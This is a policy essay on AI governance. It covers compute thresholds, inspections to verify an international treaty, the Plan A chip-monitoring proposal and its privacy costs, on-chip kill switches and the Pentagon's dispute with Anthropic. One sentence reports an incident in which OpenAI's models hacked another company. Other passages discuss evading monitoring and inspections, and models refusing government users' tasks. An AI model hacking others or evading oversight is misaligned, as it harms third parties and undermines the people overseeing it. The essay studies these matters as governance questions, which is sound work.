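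Research by AI systems is an even bigger problem. The draft lets people go on running existing models, partly because, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that those models could speed up AI research much. That assumption is out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, which is still a lot. Interviewing human researchers does nothing about models that find better training methods by themselves. Governments would have to control what people use those models for, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures than controlling training.

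### Training compute at the frontier in 2026

Ordinary laws with compute thresholds have the same problem as the hypothetical treaty above. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less than that.

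A law that covers only models above 10^26 FLOP would therefore miss most of that year's Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked another company, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's disclosure law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

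The recommended threshold fell by a factor of ten fairly soon after SB 53 came into force, which looks like the tightening that critics predict. But the duties are mostly about disclosure, and the change would apply to large developers that are mostly regulated already or obvious candidates for regulation. The recommendation was also based on new evidence. The same reduction would be far more worrying in a law that banned training or applied to everybody.

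Lowering the number may not be enough, though, because a model's capability depends on more than compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a similar problem with a voluntary scheme. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems.

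According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. A limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5, which scores 137, before it stopped the more capable o3, which scores 149. Companies could also easily make their loss look worse, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. He would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much a model speeds up AI research. A regulator who followed this advice would make fewer mistakes than one who just kept lowering a compute threshold, but would need to see much more of what goes on inside a company.

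Kaplan's disclosure caused some alarm among people who had hoped for an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for most plans that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more. He guessed that one of these might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10^26.

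At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s would need 200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and finishing in four months would take about 10,000 chips. Intelligence services could probably find a facility of that size. With threefold yearly progress, training the same model would take only 1,000 chips after about two years and 100 after about four. With sixfold progress, these times shrink to about 15 months and two and a half years. Inspectors could therefore probably still catch anyone trying to repeat a typical 2026 frontier run, but they might lose that ability before the end of the decade.

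### Whether the method slides by itself

Critics can use these numbers to argue that even honest officials would have to inspect smaller clusters every year to keep the ban working, which is a stronger objection than the usual warning about power-hungry officials. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction of "increasingly draconian measures" would then follow from the method itself. Scher and colleagues more or less concede this if research continues, which is why they want to restrict that research.

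The draft also allows the rules to be tightened quickly. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The technical body could also test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits needed to change. Such testing is a reasonable safeguard against tightening without evidence, at least if the tests are good and somebody outside the organisation can see them.

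An appendix sketches how countries might reach the full agreement in stages, beginning with joint declarations and voluntary disclosures. Scher and colleagues call the sequence hypothetical, but they hope modest steps will prepare the way for stricter ones. Critics who suspect that early measures are a foundation for something bigger are right about this proposal, but Scher and colleagues say so openly, and governments would have to negotiate the binding limits before they could take effect. They think the agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but less than the present course.

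Governments don't have to tighten a limit on computing power as methods improve. If they only wanted time to repair their defences, they could let it expire. MIRI can't accept that for superintelligence, so a ban of the kind it proposes would have to keep tightening for as long as methods improve. Not every law that mentions FLOP would have to do so.

### The case for acting early

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett treats the critics' concern about control as a reason to act soon, because restraint gets more intrusive the longer governments wait. He lists fifteen ways they could lose the option of restraint. He classes hardware that nobody can track as difficult to reverse, and both continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A released model is in that category because people could run copies of it on small clusters.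 Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

His argument is convincing about tracing chips. Under MIRI's draft, governments that had kept no records would have four months to reconstruct years of sales and search for clusters that owners might be hiding. If sellers had registered large batches of chips from the beginning, much of that search would be unnecessary. Registration intrudes slightly on a limited number of buyers, and it might well spare many other people a greater intrusion.

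Some of his other proposals are less modest than he suggests. He wants new AI chips to work only if they can prove their location, using a mechanism that nobody can switch off. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. A university that can no longer buy its own chips becomes dependent on a handful of cloud companies, and if governments never decide to restrain AI, it will have lost its independence for nothing. These measures wouldn't stop anyone from training a model, but they would make it easier for a later government, including one with worse motives, to stop people from training one.

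Barnett also has no way to tell when the preparations are sufficient. He says there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so they should act conservatively. This is sensible advice about an irreversible danger, but by itself it would justify almost any additional precaution. It would be easier to accept if each measure came with a stated limit, such as the smallest cluster that governments would ever register.

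None of his recommendations would slow algorithmic progress, which is their biggest gap. He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he leaves these out of the early steps. Tracking chips would make a future halt easier to enforce at first, and it would probably make the first year or two much less intrusive. After that, if methods kept improving at anything like the historical rate, governments would face the same choice between policing smaller computers, policing research and giving up the limit.

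## Inspecting AI chips and the privacy of their users

Enforcing a limit on computing power requires someone to find out what AI chips are doing, and that person may learn a lot about the chips' users. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping to a rule or agreement, can range from counting chips to reading conversations.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published one of the most detailed schemes, "AI 2040: Plan A". It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China put nearly all AI chips under mutual inspection, let AI development continue below a ceiling that they raise together, and delay superintelligence until about 2040. Some readers called this a "global panopticon".

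### What inspectors would see under Plan A

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote some of the plan's text, though he isn't one of its listed authors. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) describe the controls, which run roughly from the factory to the finished model:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and deliver only to licensed customers. Inspectors from both countries check that they do.
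- Buyers, such as Google, register too, and need further permission to resell.
- Investigators trace the chips already in use through sales records and the enormous electricity demand of big data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks they would find 98.5%.
- Owners move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which must be very secure against cyberattack. The other country's auditors can inspect them.
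- Any data centre that trains AI publishes basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and proves that it is running the code it claims to run.
- The chips eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. Alexander says this may not be ready in time, so there might be cruder kill switches at first.
- After 2030, companies stop training new open-weight models.

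Inspectors who only count and locate chips learn who owns how many and where. That information is commercially sensitive but reveals little about anyone's private life. Proving which code a data centre runs raises more privacy concerns, because the evidence has to come from inside it.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to check what a data centre's AI chips are doing. Network taps copy the data travelling along the data centre's cables. A small secure device computes a hash of the data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. Inspectors later pick some records at random, and the operator has to produce them in a facility with no outside connection, where computers can repeat the calculation. If a record doesn't match its fingerprint, the operator has changed it, and if the repeated calculation gives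 a different result, the chips were doing something other than what the operator declared.

Checking a random sample of computations takes much less work than checking all of them. If inspectors check a random fraction s of all computations, and an operator hides k forbidden ones among them, the chance that the inspectors miss every forbidden one is (1 − s)^k. When s is 0.1%, an operator who hides 1,000 computations escapes detection 37% of the time, and one who hides 5,000 escapes less than 1% of the time. A large training run involves far more than 5,000 computations.

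Sampling also partly protects users. If someone sends an AI model 10,000 requests a year, inspectors would check about ten of them. But the operator can't know in advance which ten, so it has to keep all 10,000 until the inspectors choose. According to MIRI, the captured evidence can identify each forward pass (a single run of the model). *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes the same design, treats the evidence as confidential. This is necessary because the evidence can include what people wrote.

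Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates a few years, if governments make a serious effort. It says one verification scheme would need new hardware in data centres and a special data centre that both sides have verified. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists unsolved problems as basic as whether splitting an optical signal leaves it too weak to use without amplification.

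The hardware firm Amodo Design has graded the roughly 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's approach requires. The paper on *Fides*, an open-source test version of one of the taps, reports that Amodo graded four tasks as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre together, which would at least show what works.

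### How much use would stay private

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) makes the strongest privacy objection to the plan. The essay points out that optical taps would give governments physical access, in plain text, to nearly everything people do with AI. The AI Futures Project expects almost the whole economy to run on AI by then. People would use it to run businesses and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read the traffic could read most of what matters. The essay compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

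Plan A does promise zero data retention, a commitment by an AI provider not to store what users send or receive. The critic thinks the promise is thin, because it comes with caps on how much computing each level of privacy can cover. The share of computing is easy to work out if all three caps are full:

| Level of privacy | Worldwide cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total | Computing per person, for 8 billion people |
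|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One chip for every 80,000 people |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% | One chip for every 80 people |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | 12.5 chips each |

"Probabilistic" presumably means that providers would keep a random sample. The AI Futures Project answered the essay without disputing the figures.

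The private shares are larger early on. In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the caps applied then, the 100,000 fully private chips would be 0.05% of the total and the 100 million partly private ones would be half. These shares then shrink because the caps stay fixed while the total grows.

A share of computing also doesn't translate directly into a share of conversations. Suppose one H100 running a modest model produces 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. Then 100,000 H100s could give everyone on Earth about 1,000 tokens a day, or roughly 800 words. That is enough for a short private chat about a medical problem, but far less than a company needs to run AI agents around the clock. The fully private models would also be comparatively weak.

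The critic's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that neither the United States nor China has much reason to check that the other is deleting its own citizens' conversations, though each would check carefully that the other wasn't training forbidden models. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal, but the critic found nothing comparable to make them keep the privacy promise, which could drop out of the final agreement.

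A member of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies in fewer countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how they train it. The member accepted that the two governments could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether that isn't equally true of the other plans.

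Another commenter answered that for any plan to disperse power, there is a very similar plan that concentrates power in the hands of whoever carries it out. "Plan A but without ZDR" is one such plan, and the negotiating governments would have strong reasons to prefer it.

Most importantly, the reply concedes that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of AI use under zero data retention. If so, the features that most alarm critics are optional. This helps if legislators read the reply before drafting a law, but it also raises the question of why the plan includes such tight caps.

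A member of the project behind Plan A gives one reason for monitoring what people ask the legal models in a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026). Once those models are as good as top human experts, a secret AI effort would want to use them for its research, and monitoring is meant to stop that. The project's best guess is that a secret effort would have about a 10% chance of reaching AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040. It puts the chance that the deal itself falls apart or badly degrades by then at about 50%.

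Most of the privacy problem comes from trying to stop people from using AI for forbidden research. An inspector can often recognise a large training run from the amount of data moving between chips, without reading any of it, so governments that only want to limit training can leave most conversations alone. But a request for help with a new training method looks much the same from outside as a request for help with a novel. To tell them apart, a person or some software has to read the content.

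### Alexander's defence

Alexander thinks the talk of dystopia is absurd. He compares Plan A's chip controls to the American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also protect their stock against theft and record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Xanax still costs about $14 a month. The rules annoy doctors and patients a great deal and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they haven't turned the country into a police state. He says AI chips should be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them.

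He estimates that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. These numbers are rough. His first guess was from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. He also expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few percent, which would be hardly noticeable because the price of a given amount of computing already falls by about 30% a year.

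The comparison works well for factories and large buyers. It is much weaker for what happens inside the data centre. A pharmacy's records show that a patient collected some Xanax, but not what she told her psychiatrist. Somebody who inspects AI traffic might well see the equivalent of that conversation. The medicine rules also reach all the way down to named patients, so they aren't a very good example of regulation that leaves the end user alone. (Plan A, to be fair, wouldn't make people register to use AI.)

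Medicines also have a narrow use, whereas much of the economy depends on AI chips. If the government cut off the supply of Xanax, patients would suffer, but newspapers and opposition parties would carry on. Alexander's comparison is a good answer to people who think any inspection of chip factories leads to tyranny, but we can't learn much from it about the taps or the shut-off switch.

Alexander also mentions cocaine, a comparison that is less favourable to regulation. Banning it led to police raids without warning, street searches and drug cartels. AI chips are more like Xanax for now, partly because they are expensive and nobody needs one at home. Alexander says the largest successful training run spread over separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. According to Plan A, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take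 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

The plan calls for considering a tradable cap on consumer hardware, or a redesign of consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI, if production looks likely to double. At present growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI made the economy boom. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but the controls would then cover consumer hardware as well as specialised chips. The fall in compute needs described in the previous section could make these controls necessary sooner.

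### The chip rules of January 2026

Alexander also argues that the United States already has rules of this kind and hardly anyone noticed. He lists five requirements for chipmakers. They must make sure that their customers are properly identified, that those customers screen their own customers, that nobody passes on the weights of models trained on the chips without telling the US government, that the chips are physically secure, and that an outside laboratory has tested them. He says the Trump administration "quietly enacted all of them".

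The official text is *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. It contains versions of all five. Companies receiving the chips must screen remote users and get the bureau's approval before transferring the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security and list intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment.

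But the rule applies to a much smaller group than Alexander's list suggests. It covers exports to China and Macau of chips no more powerful than roughly Nvidia's H200. An American university that buys the same chips for its own use doesn't have to do any of this. The rule also loosened the previous policy, under which officials normally refused such exports. They now consider applications case by case if the exporter meets the conditions. One condition limits a chip's exports to half the computing power that American customers have received from the same product.

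So the rule is good evidence that a government can demand this information from chip companies without much difficulty. The bureau expected it to add only about 100 applications a year and about 28 hours of paperwork. The rule is weak evidence of how Americans would react if the same conditions applied to them.

Such rules can also give officials wide discretion. Under this one, the bureau may withdraw a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason". The bureau issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, as the law on export controls allows. By the measure Kapoor and Narayanan proposed, that makes the rule somewhat more extraordinary than its fairly mild content alone would suggest.

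Alexander's other example of existing surveillance is OpenAI. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned his ChatGPT account months earlier because of posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. Alexander takes this as proof that chatbot conversations are not private today, and he thinks Plan A's zero data retention is the only likely way to make them private. He is right that they are not private now. But with the caps, Plan A would protect only a small part of AI use, and it is easier for a customer who distrusts one company to switch to another than to switch governments.

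### The end of new open-weight models

A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer sends nothing to a provider, so a tap in a data centre has nothing to record. Plan A would gradually close off this alternative. Nobody would search for models people had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the monitored models each year.

Alexander accepts that the ban is a "genuine cost to freedom", though he suspects it might turn out to be small. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train. If a model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may not want to give it away even without the ban. Developers cannot enforce safeguards on an open-weight model, so if such models become good enough at hacking, he expects governments to restrict them with or without Plan A.

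In return, the plan would require companies to publish their research, so that any firm with enough chips could build a comparable model. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Governments would then discuss what to ban, although the plan doesn't specify how they would settle disagreements. The AI Futures Project hopes that publishing research would also spread power among more companies.

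Published research doesn't replace what an individual loses, however. A journalist or a small clinic can download a model and use it in private, but they can't use a published method that requires $10 billion of computing.

Alexander himself doubts that politicians would keep both halves of the exchange. A less idealistic government could pass the ban without the duty to publish. It could also keep its citizens away from foreign models fairly easily, because foreign companies tend to block American users when the US government tells them to. Technically skilled people could get around the block, and he points out that they are the same people who use open-weight models now.

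He lists three drawbacks, which he calls "substantial": the heavier burden on the chip industry, a possible tax on consumer hardware until manufacturers can redesign it, and the ban on new open-weight models. He leaves out the access that taps would give governments to everyday AI use, which worries the critic most.

### Checking less

Well before Plan A, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) warned that controls on computing could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets, hurt the economy and concentrate power. It advised governments to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, and reserve compute controls for dangers serious enough to justify acting in advance. It also recommended regular reviews of the controls and legal safeguards against abuse. Plan A mostly follows the advice about small-scale computing,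 at least until consumer hardware becomes a problem, but its caps on zero data retention fit badly with the advice about privacy.

There are several ways to check on chips without reading so much, but none of them does everything that Plan A's designers want.

The least intrusive method is to measure only the type or size of a workload, which doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange huge updates to the model, whereas a chip answering questions mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could remove the fast cables between racks of chips and limit the speed of the remaining ones. At 10 megabytes a second, a single full update to a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 28 hours to send.

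Inspectors would still find out how busy a company was and perhaps when it was training something new, and a government could pass this on to a favoured competitor. The bigger weakness is that some training methods compress the updates by a factor of about 150 and send them only once every few minutes. With those methods, the same speed limit might slow training tenfold instead of making it hopeless, although nobody has tried them at frontier scale. Reinforcement learning is also harder to tell apart from serving customers, because the model spends much of that stage producing answers.

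Repeating a sample of the work in an isolated facility catches more but also exposes more. How much could leak depends on how good the isolation is. If engineers could hold hidden leaks to 1,000 bits a second, stealing a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but stealing a page of text would take only 20 seconds. So the facility could protect a company's weights quite well and still leak a valuable training trick or a politician's private questions. The people in charge of the facility would be best placed to abuse it, since they can choose which records to look at unless the selection is truly random.

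Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this. They are a cryptographic method that lets an operator prove a statement about a computation, such as "this output came from the approved model", without revealing the data. Inspectors would learn that the statement was true and almost nothing else. MIRI treats these proofs as a second option, to be used if they mature.

The main obstacle is that proving a step can currently take about a million times as much computing as the step itself. If a data centre set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it could prove one step in a billion. That might be enough to catch a big violation, since the operator wouldn't know which steps the inspectors would choose. But the operator could fake about a billion steps before it should expect to be caught, and it might secretly send out tens of terabytes of data that way. Earlier proof systems have also contained errors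 that let people prove false statements.

If the proofs worked, a government would have much less to abuse. But the proofs would only show that the approved model had run, not whether somebody had used it to design a better AI. Plan A's designers would therefore have to choose between strong privacy and a ban on using legal models for secret research.

### Putting the controls in the chip

Instead of watching the cables, governments could require chips to have built-in features that report or restrict what the chips do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. They might prove where a chip is, report how heavily its owner uses it, or block it from joining a large cluster without permission.

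A location report reveals little about users. A usage report reveals somewhat more, though neither needs to include the text of any conversation. But the millions of chips already in data centres weren't designed to produce these reports, and a new chip would have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access and plenty of time. Two rival countries would also have to trust the same chip, even though one of them probably designed it. That is why MIRI prefers taps, which let each side rely on simple devices that it trusts.

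Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objects that on-chip controls create a mandated vulnerability. Manufacturers normally try to remove any feature that would let an outsider interfere with a chip, but the law would require them to add one. Anyone who stole the right key or found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to disable hospitals, banks and military systems at once. The objection is very strong against a remote shut-off switch, weaker against a chip that can only report its location, and weaker still against a tap, which sits outside the chip and can't turn it off.

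A legitimate holder of the key could misuse it too. The critic of Plan A imagines that China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China could then gain an advantage by disabling the chips on both sides, for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. An unstable president could also disable them on impulse. The threat of retaliation is supposed to deter both countries, but a warning of dangerous AI would be much more ambiguous than a radar image of incoming missiles.

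Operating licences are one way to spread this power. The chip runs only while it holds a digital licence that expires after, say, a month, and states issue new ones by signing them with secret keys. The licence doesn't have to contain any information about what the chip is doing. What matters most is how many signatures the chip requires:

| Signatures that the chip requires | Who can stop it | Who can keep it running |
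|---|---|---|
| Both of two states | Either state alone | Only the two together |
| Any three of five states | Any three together | Any three together |
| Any one of five states | Only all five together | Any state alone |

Plan A's switch, which either country could use, works like the first row. It enforces the deal strictly but also gives each country power over the other's economy. If one signature out of five is enough, no single government can shut down a rival, or a domestic company that a foreign signatory is willing to license. But a state that wants to break the agreement could keep signing licences for its own forbidden training run. Requiring only one signature would still stop thieves and smugglers without state backing.

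Requiring three signatures out of five would make both kinds of abuse harder if the five states are independent of one another. A superpower with two dependable allies among the five would have as much power as if it held the only key. Even with independent states, the licences would protect companies and countries better than individuals, because governments that disagree about almost everything else might all refuse a licence to a service that their dissidents use.

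## How power over model releases can be misused: the United States in 2026

A government can gain a great deal of power by deciding which AI models the public may use, even if it never inspects a chip. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that this power would be very easy to abuse because the terms used in AI safety can be stretched to cover so much. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs are a mistake, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

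His most awkward example is "autonomy risk", which normally means the danger that an AI system acts outside human control. Safety researchers do worry about models that disobey, and a model trained to refuse unconstitutional orders would be acting on its own judgement, so an official could apply the term to it without changing its meaning much.

Patel's argument has four steps, and each of them needs something to be true:

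- The law contains a vague standard. This helps a dishonest official only if nobody can make him say what the standard means. A published test with a pass mark would make the tariff excuse hard to sustain, whereas judges who defer to the official's reading would make it easy.
- The official can block a release or take a model off the market. He needs a licensing law, or an older power that stretches far enough, and it has to take effect before a judge looks at it.
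- Delay is expensive. Suppose that giving in to an improper demand costs a company C, while fighting costs it L a week for w weeks. Even a company that is certain to win in court will give in if C is less than L × w. If giving in costs $500 million and each week off the market costs $50 million, the company won't wait more than ten weeks for a ruling.
- Other companies comply without an order. They have to know what happened to the first company and expect the same treatment. After that the official may only have to ask, and a court has no order to review.

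Patel accepts that some regulation is inevitable, and that it could help companies take precautions that none of them can take alone. But he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a would-be despot couldn't use. He would prefer to ban particular destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, and to pass laws against government misuse of AI. Neither requires anyone to approve a model in advance. However, a ban on cyberattacks works mostly by punishing people afterwards, which is little use against a catastrophe that nobody can repair.

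### Military exemptions

Even an honest regulator may fail to restrict one of the most dangerous users of AI, the state itself. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) expects governments to restrict civilians while racing each other to build military AI. His precedent is nuclear technology, where governments regulated civilian power so heavily that the industry stagnated, but also built the most dangerous weapons in history. He thinks AI rules would likewise slow useful products while drones, predictive policing and propaganda continued, so the worst uses would advance faster than the rest.

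The European Union's AI Act of 2024 fits the first part of this prediction. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them, partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A system that also has civilian uses must comply with the Act for those uses.

But European armies would have been just as free to buy AI without the Act, so the exemption doesn't show that the Act made military AI any worse. To show that regulation does harm here, Tabarrok would need evidence that civilian rules push money or engineers towards military work. His nuclear example doesn't provide it, because rules for power stations can hardly have caused the bomb, which came before the nuclear power industry.

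Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied to Tabarrok that regulation often misfires, but that having no regulation of very advanced AI would be even more dangerous. His minimal proposal was to make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. This would not give officials the power to block a release. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was more worried about regulation. He thought that rules strict enough to satisfy people who consider catastrophe very likely might themselves cause one, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe, though he wasn't sure how likely this was.

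In the United States, a company wanted to limit how the armed forces used its model, and the government wanted the limits removed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Biden administration agreed in the summer of 2024 to use Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, described the contract's history on the podcast EconTalk in March 2026. Among other uses, the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and weapons that find and kill people without human oversight. The Trump administration kept both restrictions when it expanded the contract in 2025 to as much as $200 million. That autumn Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those two.

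The disagreement was partly about what the law already allows. Ball points out that intelligence agencies can legally buy location data collected by phone apps. The need for people to go through the data limited how much agencies could use it, and AI removes that limit. Patel estimates that AI could check all 100 million security cameras in America once every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. A ban on unlawful surveillance therefore protects people much less than it used to.

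The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the negotiations ended. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

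Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Agencies with no role in warfare, such as the Office of Personnel Management, blocked Claude almost immediately.

The formal designation of March 3 was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Ball says it barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but not in their other work. It was still a severe penalty. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Ball says officials had typically used the designation against companies from hostile countries.

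### The government's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon had a serious reason to want different terms, because an army can't easily depend on a supplier who may refuse to help in the middle of a war. Patel is furious about the punishment, but says that as defense secretary he would probably have turned down the contract too. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, while keeping the right to cancel if Musk decided that Congress hadn't authorised a war.

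According to Wiblin, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argues that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian, and that in a democracy elected leaders should decide this rather than company executives. The blogger Ben Thompson thinks that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, no government will let a private company build it unless the government is firmly in charge.

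Michael's memorandum of March 2 listed more specific worries. It said that a model is a black box in which its maker could have concealed biases or back doors, and that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. Michael later said in court papers that Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

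The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit accepted much of this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas stresses that Anthropic deliberately trains values and restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. He concludes that the Pentagon was therefore entitled to doubt that Claude would do what it needed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), published by a conservative think tank, Joel Thayer agrees that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of something that operations depend on.

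All of this is a good argument for ending the contract, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with, but a much weaker one for the rest of the punishment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. During the case, the government backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. One of the refusals happened because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped solve the problem.

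The government's strongest remaining argument is that a company that disapproves of a customer can train its next model to refuse more requests, and tests may not reveal every refusal. But this is true of any AI supplier. Wiblin adds that the Pentagon soon accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. He says that if the government had been acting on Thompson's reasoning, it would presumably have proposed rules for the whole industry instead of punishing one company.

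### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the cases went to different courts. By April 8 a California judge had blocked the wider government ban, but the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the other designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The appeals court preferred to risk financial harm to one company rather than have judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

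In her final decision on August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and that it should have given the company a hearing before penalising it. The law also required the Pentagon to determine that no milder measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which ones it had considered. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

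The D.C. Circuit decided the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. An extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that Judge Katsas relied mostly on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since it was founded, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down, so Katsas concluded that it did so because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

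The order of events shows that Anthropic's opinions alone had not provoked the Pentagon, but they may still have affected how severe the punishment was. In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic had begun behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and gave this as one reason the risk had become unacceptable.

The judges also disagreed about what a supply chain risk is. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it, which makes the company's motive irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk simply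 by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

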